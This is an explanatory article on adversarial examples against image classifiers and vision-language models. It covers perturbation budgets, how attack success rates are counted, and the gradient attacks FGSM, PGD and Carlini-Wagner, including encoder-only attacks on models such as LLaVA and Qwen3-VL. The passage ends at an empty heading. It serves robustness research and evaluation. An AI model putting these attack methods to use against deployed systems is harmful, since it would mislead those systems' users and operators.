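# Adversarial examples in image models: why they arise and what attack success rates show

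## What is an adversarial example, and what does an attack success rate measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, while people still see the original class. In the best-known cases the input is a photograph. A network that correctly classifies a picture of a car, for example, misclassifies it after a change that a person can hardly see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term, but researchers had already fooled the simple classifiers used in spam filters by 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

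An attack success rate is the fraction of images on which an attack succeeds, so it depends on which images the researchers counted and what they let the attacker do. Attacks on ordinarily trained image models succeed on nearly every image. Whether this proves a fundamental vulnerability, as people often claim, depends on those choices and on what "fundamental" means.

### Images, classifiers and gradients

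A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Images in CIFAR-10, a popular test collection, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Images from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, are commonly used at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 numbers. Each number is usually a whole-number brightness level from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255, so the scale runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. An image is then a point, x, in a space with one dimension for each number.

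A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network gives each label a probability and returns the most probable one. Its loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label, y. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to y, so it is about 0.01 when that probability is 99 per cent and about 4.6 when it is 1 per cent.

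The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each number in a set increases. In training, those numbers are the network's weights, and the training program adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels slightly to increase the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, which is why Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, could make adversarial examples with so little computation.

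### What the attacker may do

The attacker adds a change δ, called the perturbation, to the input x. The attack succeeds if the network's top label for x + δ differs from y and the size of δ is within the perturbation budget, ε. There are two standard measures of size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

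*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, set the budgets that most later work uses. They are 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ on ImageNet. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight brightness levels. Changing every value by the full amount gives an L2 distance of (8/255) × √3,072, or 1.74, from the original image. By comparison, two images of pure random noise are typically about 22.6 apart.

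The two norms limit changes to an image in different ways. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 levels, or a single value by half the full range. Image size also matters. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows each value to change half as much as the CIFAR-10 budget does, but across 150,528 values it adds up to an L2 length of about 6.1, more than three times the length for CIFAR-10. Success rates measured with different norms, budgets or image sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

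Researchers choose small budgets so that an attack doesn't change an image's true class. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey, and neither a person nor a model could do better than guess. But a real attacker with a sticker or paint has no reason to stay within a small budget. For this reason, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They keep it because a model that fails under such tight restrictions will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

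An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as a success, or targeted, where the model must give a particular wrong label chosen in advance. Szegedy and colleagues used targeted attacks, searching for the smallest change that would make the model assign an image to a chosen class while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Every targeted success on a correctly classified image is also an untargeted success, so a 60 per cent targeted rate is more impressive than a 60 per cent untargeted rate.

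An attack's success rate also depends on what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. They may see the model's probabilities or only its final label, or they may have to build the attack on another model and hope it transfers. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attacks, on the security principle that a defender shouldn't rely on the design staying secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. But a high white-box success rate doesn't show how often an attacker without the weights would succeed.

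### Counting successes

Suppose a model sees 1,000 test images and classifies 940 correctly. An attacker then perturbs those 940, and the model still gets 740 right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 940 / 1,000 | 94% |
| Accuracy under attack | 740 / 1,000 | 74% |
| Error rate under attack | 260 / 1,000 | 26% |
| Success rate among images first classified correctly | 200 / 940 | 21.3% |

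The last two rows are both called "attack success rate". The 26 per cent figure includes 60 images that the model got wrong before the attack, so it counts the model's own mistakes as successful attacks. The 21.3 per cent figure leaves them out. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower count. It also gives the identity that links the rows, which is that accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. Here that is 0.94 × (1 − 0.213) = 0.74.

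Papers differ on which images they count when calculating the success rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar-image classifiers, counts only images that were classified correctly before the attack. *ASP* (2018), which proposed a fast attack, defines the success rate as one minus accuracy, and *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) also divides by all inputs. The choice hardly matters for a model with 99 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. If the model's accuracy is 50 per cent, however, an attack that changes nothing scores 50 per cent when all images count and zero when only correctly classified images do. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what researchers assume attackers know, warns that a success rate "rewards attacking already poorly performing models". It proposes a relative score that is negative when an attack does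 worse than leaving the images unaltered, and positive otherwise.

Comparing defences requires the clean accuracy as well as the success rate, because the narrow count includes only images the model classified correctly before the attack, and so leaves out any accuracy a defence loses on clean images. A model with 95 per cent clean accuracy and a 40 per cent success rate against it classifies 57 per cent of images correctly under attack. A model with 60 per cent clean accuracy and a 30 per cent success rate against it classifies only 42 per cent correctly, despite the lower success rate.

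Several attacks raise a further question, which is how to combine them. Say one attack fools the model on 150 of the 940 images and another on 120, with 70 in common. Neither figure is the right one for the model's weakness. A real attacker would try both and break 200, so Carlini and colleagues ask for the count image by image, with an image marked as lost if any attack beats it. (AutoAttack, the field's standard test, works this way: it runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before.)

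A success rate means little without the attack's budget, which is the limit on how much the attacker may change the image. An attacker with no limit can reach 100 per cent against any model, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. For unlimited attacks, the informative number is how much the attacker had to change the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore fix the success rate at 90 per cent and report how large a change is needed to reach it.

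### Why successes and failures differ as evidence

These tests aim to measure robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can move up or down by as many as eight levels or stay where it is, which makes 17 options. That gives up to 17 to the power 3,072 altered images, a number with about 3,780 digits. Nobody can check them all, and Croce and colleagues note that finding the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard (no known method stays fast as the problem grows) even for a network with a single layer.

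So researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the model and measuring the share of test images it still classifies correctly. When an attack succeeds, anyone can confirm it by feeding the altered image to the model and seeing the wrong label. But a failed attack shows only that this search, with these settings, found nothing, and a better search might succeed. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low, apart from the sampling error of using a finite set of test images.

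A measured robust accuracy of zero is more reliable than a high one, because a stronger attack could still lower the high one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 per cent clean accuracy and 0 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, which no future attack can reduce. If a defended model measures 70 per cent, its true robust accuracy is at most 70 per cent and may be lower.

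In practice, failing to find an attack has been weak evidence that none exists. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal", since the defender has to show that no attack works. They observe that attacks very often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them. They suggest some simple checks, such as whether the success rate drops as the attack's budget grows, or stays below 100 per cent when the budget is unlimited. Either result means the attack is broken, and the model may be no more robust than before. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still finds that evaluations of attack algorithms "often suffer from methodological flaws".

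Random testing doesn't solve this problem, because it can miss rare faults that an attacker would deliberately look for. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion. Only a mathematical proof can bound robust accuracy from below, by showing that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer for a given image. The share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack, and the gap between those two figures can be large.

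### Four claims under one name

People who call adversarial examples a fundamental vulnerability may mean any of four claims, and evidence for one can provide no support for another.

**Claim A is that every ordinarily trained network is vulnerable.** Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and wrote of "intrinsic blind spots". Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call vulnerability "a fundamental consequence of the dominant supervised learning paradigm". These statements concern the usual way of training and leave open whether other ways could avoid the problem. Ilyas and colleagues expect it to last as long as nobody explicitly discourages models from using fragile patterns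 in the data, and Goodfellow and colleagues insist that deep networks can at least represent functions that resist attack. Attack success rates on undefended models are direct evidence about claim A, but about little else.

**Claim B: every known training method leaves substantial vulnerability.** Vassilev and colleagues write that building models that resist such attacks while staying accurate "remains an open problem". A year later, Salvatore and colleagues judge networks "still nowhere near as robust as human vision". *Position* (2025), a paper mostly about language models, calls progress "slow even for simple 'toy' problems" and gives small perturbations as its example. Supporting Claim B requires success rates from attacks built to beat the best defended models. The claim covers only the training methods known now, so a better method could make it false.

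**Claim C is that no classifier of high-dimensional images can be robust.** This is the strongest of the four claims. Successful attacks can't establish it, because it covers classifiers that nobody has built, so it needs a mathematical proof. Vassilev and colleagues write only that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review several impossibility proofs. One, by Shafahi and colleagues, covers even perfect classifiers, but it assumes that the images of each class are spread widely enough through the space of all possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel's team measured real image collections and found that the classes occupy far too little of that space for the proof to apply.

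An adversarial example can be defined as an altered image that the classifier labels incorrectly, so that a perfect classifier has none. It can also be defined as an altered image that the classifier labels differently from the original. Under this second definition, even a perfect classifier can have many adversarial examples, wherever two true classes lie close together. The two definitions nearly always agree for small changes to ordinary photographs, so experimenters seldom choose between them.

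**Claim D is that attackers can exploit deployed systems in practice.** Vassilev and colleagues say that attacks on machine-learning systems "have been demonstrated under real-world conditions", a statement that also covers tampering with training data and theft of private information. A white-box success rate on test images is weak evidence for claim D, because researchers who measure it assume that the attacker has the weights, controls the exact pixels and has a motive. Carlini and colleagues doubted that attackers have a motive even in researchers' favourite example, the altered road sign, because few people would make money by confusing a self-driving car.

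Claim D can also hold when no one has computed a small perturbation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images. These edits don't require a gradient, and most of them would have exceeded a perturbation budget of 8/255.

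## Where do the near-total success rates come from?

The near-total success rates come from white-box attacks on undefended models. Some of these attacks search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so their main result is the size of that change. Others set a limit on the size of the change and search for the most damaging one within it, and their success rates depend heavily on that limit.

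### The smallest change that works

For an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues wanted the shortest change r, in the L2 norm, that would make the network label x + r as l. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they minimised a sum instead:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second shrinks as the network gives more probability to the label l. The constant c sets their relative weight. For each value of c they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that follows the gradient and uses earlier steps to estimate how it is changing. The box constraint keeps each pixel within its permitted range. They varied c to find the smallest change that still produced the label l.

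The search succeeded on every image tested. Distortion was measured as the square root of the mean squared change per pixel. On AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet photographs, it averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, which is less than two of the 255 brightness levels. Most of the measurements used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. On six MNIST networks, the attack produced 100 per cent error at average distortions between 0.058 (about 15 brightness levels) and 0.14. The digits needed changes at least roughly nine times as large as the photographs did.

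Random noise did far less damage. The two MNIST networks with two hidden layers made no errors on training images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, although adversarial changes of about 0.06 had fooled them every time. With noise of standard deviation 1, the digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51 per cent. An adversarial change fools the network because of its direction, and a random change almost never points that way. A 100 per cent attack success rate therefore doesn't show how accurately a network classifies grainy photographs.

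Szegedy and colleagues then gave each network's adversarial examples to the other five. Three of the six were linear classifiers, trained with weak, medium and strong penalties on large weights. Two had two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. The last was built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. The table gives the percentage of images that each receiving network got wrong.

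| Examples made for | Linear, weak | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100 units | 200 units | Auto-encoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100 units | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
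| 200 units | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| *Unaltered training images* | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |

When examples made for one model are tested on another, the error rates range from 2 to 87.1 per cent, and some of these reflect no transfer. For example, the linear classifier with the strong penalty misclassifies 21.1 per cent of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but it also misclassifies 21.2 per cent of unaltered images. The highest rates come from the examples with the largest distortions.

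In a further experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each half. Examples made for one network caused 5.9 per cent error in the other, against about 2 per cent on unaltered images. When they scaled up the same changes, raising the distortion from 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43 per cent, while random noise of that size caused 2.7 per cent. The examples carry over between networks that share no training data, but at the smallest distortions most fool only the network they were made for.

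### One step with the gradient

An L-BFGS search needs many gradient calculations for each image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues needs one:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1 or −1. If the entries for three pixel values are 0.2, −0.01 and 3, FGSM adds ε to the first value, subtracts ε from the second and adds ε to the third. It ignores the size of the entries because an L∞ budget limits each value separately, so changing one value by the full ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change. If the loss were a linear function of the pixel values, no attack within the budget could raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues believed that networks are close to linear, and they based their explanation of adversarial examples on this.

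On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier, which is a linear model, misclassified 99.9 per cent of the images altered by FGSM, and a maxout network, which has hidden layers, misclassified 89.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15 per cent of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 per cent.

A budget of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, eight times what researchers now allow on CIFAR-10. Anyone can see a change that large, though people often quote these figures as if the changes were invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the budget on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so a good classifier should cope, and that people can still read the digits easily. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is harder to interpret because they had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation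 of about 0.5, so it isn't a tenth of the ordinary brightness scale. Their best-known picture, a panda that the network GoogLeNet relabels as a gibbon, does use an invisible change (ε = 0.007), but it is one image, and the error rates above come from the much larger budgets.

### Many small steps

A network's loss isn't really a straight line, and the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by recalculating the gradient as it goes:

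1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Calculate the gradient there and move every pixel value by a small step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then start again from another random point if time allows.

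Kurakin and colleagues had already split FGSM into small steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the version with random starts the standard attack. For CIFAR-10, they used a budget of 8 brightness levels and up to 20 steps of 2 levels each, so a pixel value can cross the whole permitted range and turn back if the gradient changes sign.

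Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD misses adversarial examples with much higher loss. They started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients won't find examples with much higher loss than PGD does. They granted that rare, isolated points with far higher loss could still exist.

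### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to looking for the smallest change, with a better search. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f measures how far the network is from giving the target label t. They built f from the network's raw scores, the numbers it computes before turning them into probabilities. It is the highest raw score among the other labels minus the raw score of t, and they count it as zero once t is ahead. At that point the second term vanishes and the search only tries to shrink δ.

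Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f, and the worst produced changes about three times as large as the best. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which earlier attacks had used. They measured its gradient near a confidently classified image as about half a million times smaller than at the nearest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large once it has moved, and the search overshoots.

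Two further details make the results trustworthy. The attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, so the attack can search over any value of w without clipping. It also rounds the finished image to whole brightness levels and adjusts it if rounding makes the attack fail, a step most earlier work had neglected. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find the smallest value of c at which the attack still succeeds.

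They tested targeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of three collections, with a target label picked at random:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, success rate | 42% | 51% | 2% |
| FGSM in many small steps, success rate | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞ version), success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, average largest change to a pixel value | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
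| The same in brightness levels | 41 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Carlini and Wagner counted a success "no matter how much change was required", and they let FGSM use whatever ε worked. FGSM still rarely produced a chosen label from ImageNet's thousand, so the near-total targeted rates depend on attacks that take many steps. The more important finding, in the last two rows, is that an attacker needs a visible change on digits but only one or two brightness levels on photographs. Carlini and Wagner write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can give an ImageNet photograph any label. That claim is slightly stronger than their own results support, because flipping the lowest bit changes a pixel by one level, and their averages were 1.5 levels for a random target and about 2.5 for the hardest.

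### Undefended models in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training still gives the same result. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, a convolutional WideResNet-28-10, that had 94.78 per cent clean accuracy and 0 per cent robust accuracy. It ranks last of 99 entries on the RobustBench leaderboard. Carlini and Wagner's figures suggest that robust accuracy falls to zero because the leaderboard allows larger changes than attacks typically need. Attacks on their CIFAR-10 network needed an average change of under 5 levels even for the hardest target label, while the leaderboard allows 8 levels and accepts any wrong label.

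Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other, have replaced convolutional networks in many systems. Some early studies found transformers more robust, but according to the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), those studies often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. The review also reports that strong PGD or Carlini-Wagner attacks reduce the accuracy of both designs to nearly zero. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) measured 1.0 per cent accuracy under PGD for an ordinary DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

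CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, does no better. It classifies an image by picking the description that fits best. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested two versions on 16 image collections with untargeted attacks. At a budget of 1/255, a single brightness level and too small a change for anyone to see, AutoAttack cut the average accuracy of the CLIP-B/16 version from 63.72 to 0.01 per cent.

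The measured accuracy of the other version, CLIP-B/32, depended heavily on the choice of attack. On STL10, a collection of ordinary photographs, its accuracy was 97 per cent without an attack, 24 per cent under PGD with 100 steps, and 3 per cent under AutoAttack. A tester who used only PGD would have concluded that the model could withstand attacks on nearly a quarter of the images.

The same work gives results at several budgets on MS-COCO, whose photographs each show several objects. The model predicts three labels per photograph, and its F1 score combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it predicts. The attack is a 100-step version of Carlini-Wagner.

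| Budget | F1 score | Share of the original score lost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 45.9 | – |
| 1/255 | 25.5 | 44% |
| 2/255 | 10.2 | 78% |
| 4/255 | 3.9 | 92% |

The loss at 1/255 is much smaller than in the single-label tests, probably because the attack has to push several correct labels out of the top three at once. With the same model and attack, a researcher could report a loss of 44 or 92 per cent depending on the budget chosen. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for attack algorithms, therefore ranks attacks across the whole range of budgets. It also found critical errors in attack software that stopped some attacks from running properly. According to the follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, the benchmark keeps the comparison fair by giving every attack the same number of passes through the model and scoring it on how close it comes to the smallest possible change.

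### When the model answers in words

Vision-language models such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL take an image and a question and reply in free text. They have no fixed list of labels, so researchers must decide what counts as a successful attack, and the success rates they report depend on that definition.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model. The encoder holds between 1.6 and 18 per cent of the parameters in the four open models they tested, so the attack needs little compute. In the untargeted version, 50 gradient steps push the encoder's output away from its output for the original image. In the targeted version, they push it towards the output for another, randomly chosen image. A separate language model compared the attacked model's one-sentence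 descriptions. At ε = 0.05, about 13 brightness levels, the description no longer matched the original in 93.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases. It matched the chosen image in only 2 to 41 per cent.

The untargeted rates depend partly on how readily the judging model labels two descriptions as different. The lowest targeted rate, for Phi-3.5-Vision, needs even more caution. Zini and colleagues call this model "highly robust" because the rate stayed near 2 per cent even at ε = 0.20. But untargeted attacks on the same model succeeded up to 97 per cent of the time. Its targeted rate also fell slightly as the perturbation budget grew, which Carlini and colleagues list as a sign of a broken attack. The low targeted rate is therefore probably due to a problem with the attack rather than the model's robustness.

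*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) provides an even clearer example of a weak attack. Fox and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on LLaVA-1.5-13B with 500 questions about photographs. The model's accuracy fell from 87.4 per cent to 79.0 per cent at a budget of 8/255, and to 51.4 per cent at 255/255. At 255/255 the attack can set each pixel to any value, so good vision couldn't protect any model. Some questions can be guessed without the image, and Fox and colleagues accepted any answer that contained a correct answer or formed part of one. Their attack also took at most 30 steps. These figures therefore can't support a claim that LLaVA is robust.

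A stronger attack on a smaller LLaVA supports this. *PA-Attack* (2026) also targets only the vision encoder, with up to 300 steps, and measures success as the share of the model's original test score that the attack removes. At 8/255 it removed 84.9 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's score, whereas Fox and colleagues removed about a tenth of the larger version's. On two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, the same budget removed only 38.0 per cent on average. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on questions about real-world scenes fell from 73.3 to 57.0, while an older attack with the same budget lowered it only to 68.2. The tests were not all the same, and the attacker had no access to the language model, so the gap between LLaVA and the newer models may reflect the attack as much as the models.

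An attack can succeed nearly 100 per cent of the time and still barely change a model's accuracy. *Mind the Spike* (2026) studied unusually large internal values, or "spikes", that appear in vision-language models while they process an image. With changes of 1/255, its attack created or removed a spike in 90 to 100 per cent of attempts on seven models. Yet Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on questions about images fell only from 72.0 to 70.4 per cent, and Qwen3-VL-32B's rose from 75.1 to 75.7. Because the attack targeted only the spikes, these small differences don't show that the models would withstand an attack on their answers.

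## Does near-linear behaviour in high dimensions explain the effect?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too close to linear. Their argument explains why a small coordinated change does more damage than much stronger random noise, and why one gradient is often enough to find such a change. It explains less well why trained classifiers draw their boundaries so close to real images. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suspected that networks are too non-linear. They suggested that tiny regions of misclassified inputs lie close to every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number, but fill so little space that ordinary test images never fall in one.

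### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If the total, w·x, is above a threshold, the classifier picks one class, and otherwise it picks the other. An attacker who adds a perturbation η changes this score by w·η. With an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can raise the score most by moving every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every product then pushes the same way, and the score rises by

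ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where n is the number of weights and m is their average size. Reversing every change lowers the score by the same amount.

If each value is raised or lowered by a coin toss, most of the products cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical shift is only εm√n. The table compares the two shifts for weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255.

| | CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) | ImageNet image (n = 150,528) |
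|---|---|---|
| Worst-case shift, εmn | 0.96 | 47.2 |
| Typical shift with random signs, εm√n | 0.017 | 0.12 |
| Ratio, √n | 55 | 388 |

The attacker's perturbation and the random one both change every value by eight brightness levels. On the smaller image, random noise would match the attacker's effect only if its own effect were 55 standard deviations from average, which never happens in practice. The same ratio holds for an L2 budget, where the best perturbation points along the weights and a random one of the same length is almost perpendicular to them.

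This is why random noise did so little damage to the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues, and why training with noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of up to ε added to every pixel. FGSM still caused 86.2 per cent error when the noise was always plus or minus ε and 90.4 per cent when it could take any value in between, compared with 89.4 per cent without noise in training.

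FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget for logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of unaltered digits and 99 per cent of digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. So a classifier can fail on nearly every altered image even if it has no hidden layers and a simple decision boundary.

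### Are deep networks linear enough?

Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common part, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of one digit step by step along the FGSM direction and plotted a maxout network's raw score for each label. The scores followed a few straight segments. The network chose wrong labels along a long unbroken stretch of that path, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples occupy only tiny pockets.

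Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a much less linear model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near particular points in image space. The network still misclassified 55.4 per cent of digits altered with FGSM, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. But when they built deeper models of this kind, every one that was non-linear enough to resist attack had a high error rate on its own training images.

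Near-linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network on a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. When both the maxout network and the other model were wrong, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's label 84.6 per cent of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3 per cent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of the shared mistakes but doesn't account for all of them. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks gave little protection. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1 per cent when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9 per cent when it targeted only one.

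Many-step attacks are evidence against a strict version of the theory. If the loss were linear everywhere within the budget, steps after the first would gain nothing. Yet in Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks on ImageNet, FGSM rarely succeeded, while its many-step version nearly always did. Part of that gap could arise even in a linear model, because with a thousand labels the best direction for the attack changes as the probabilities change.

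Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) point out in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that networks trained to resist FGSM withstand one-step attacks fairly well but still fall to attacks with many steps. They write that explaining this theoretically "remains a challenge". Training can evidently make a network nonlinear enough that its gradient at the original image is misleading, while adversarial examples remain nearby.

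### The difference between classes grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a gap in the argument even for linear models. The amount by which an attacker can shift the model's score grows with the number of input dimensions, n, but the score the attacker has to overcome can grow too.

Suppose that the average images of two classes differ by 0.1 at every pixel, always in the direction of the weight's sign. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01, their scores differ by 3.07. If the boundary lies halfway, each average image is 1.54 from it, and the attacker's shift of 0.96 isn't enough. With 150,528 weights, the distance is 75.3 and the shift is 47.2, which still isn't enough. At either size the attacker needs ε = 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. The number of pixels cancels out, so the required ε depends on how much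 the classes differ per pixel along the weights.

Tanay and Griffin tested this on images of 3s and 7s, which they enlarged from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, multiplying the number of pixels, n, by 51. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) at each size. A linear SVM finds the boundary with the widest gap between classes. Both SVMs had a 2.7 per cent error rate on unaltered digits. Fooling them on 99 per cent of the test digits took L2 perturbations of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, both lengths amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

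Enlarging a digit adds pixels but hardly any detail, and experiments with real photographs give a different result. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked many kinds of network at each size. The change needed to reach a fixed success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. Dimension therefore seems to matter for deep networks, but the team leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the images or the design of the networks.

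Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would then also place the image between the classes.

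The example depends on distinguishing attacks that fool a classifier from changes that alter the true class. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, derived exact formulas for linear classifiers that count only perturbations that preserve the true label. They found that even in these simple models, the effect of adding parameters relative to data on vulnerability depends on the measure and the setting.

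Tanay and Griffin doubted that we can learn much about deep networks from the digit results. The perturbation that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s is plainly visible and looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the one that fools GoogLeNet on the panda photograph is invisible and looks like noise.

### Boundaries that lean towards the data

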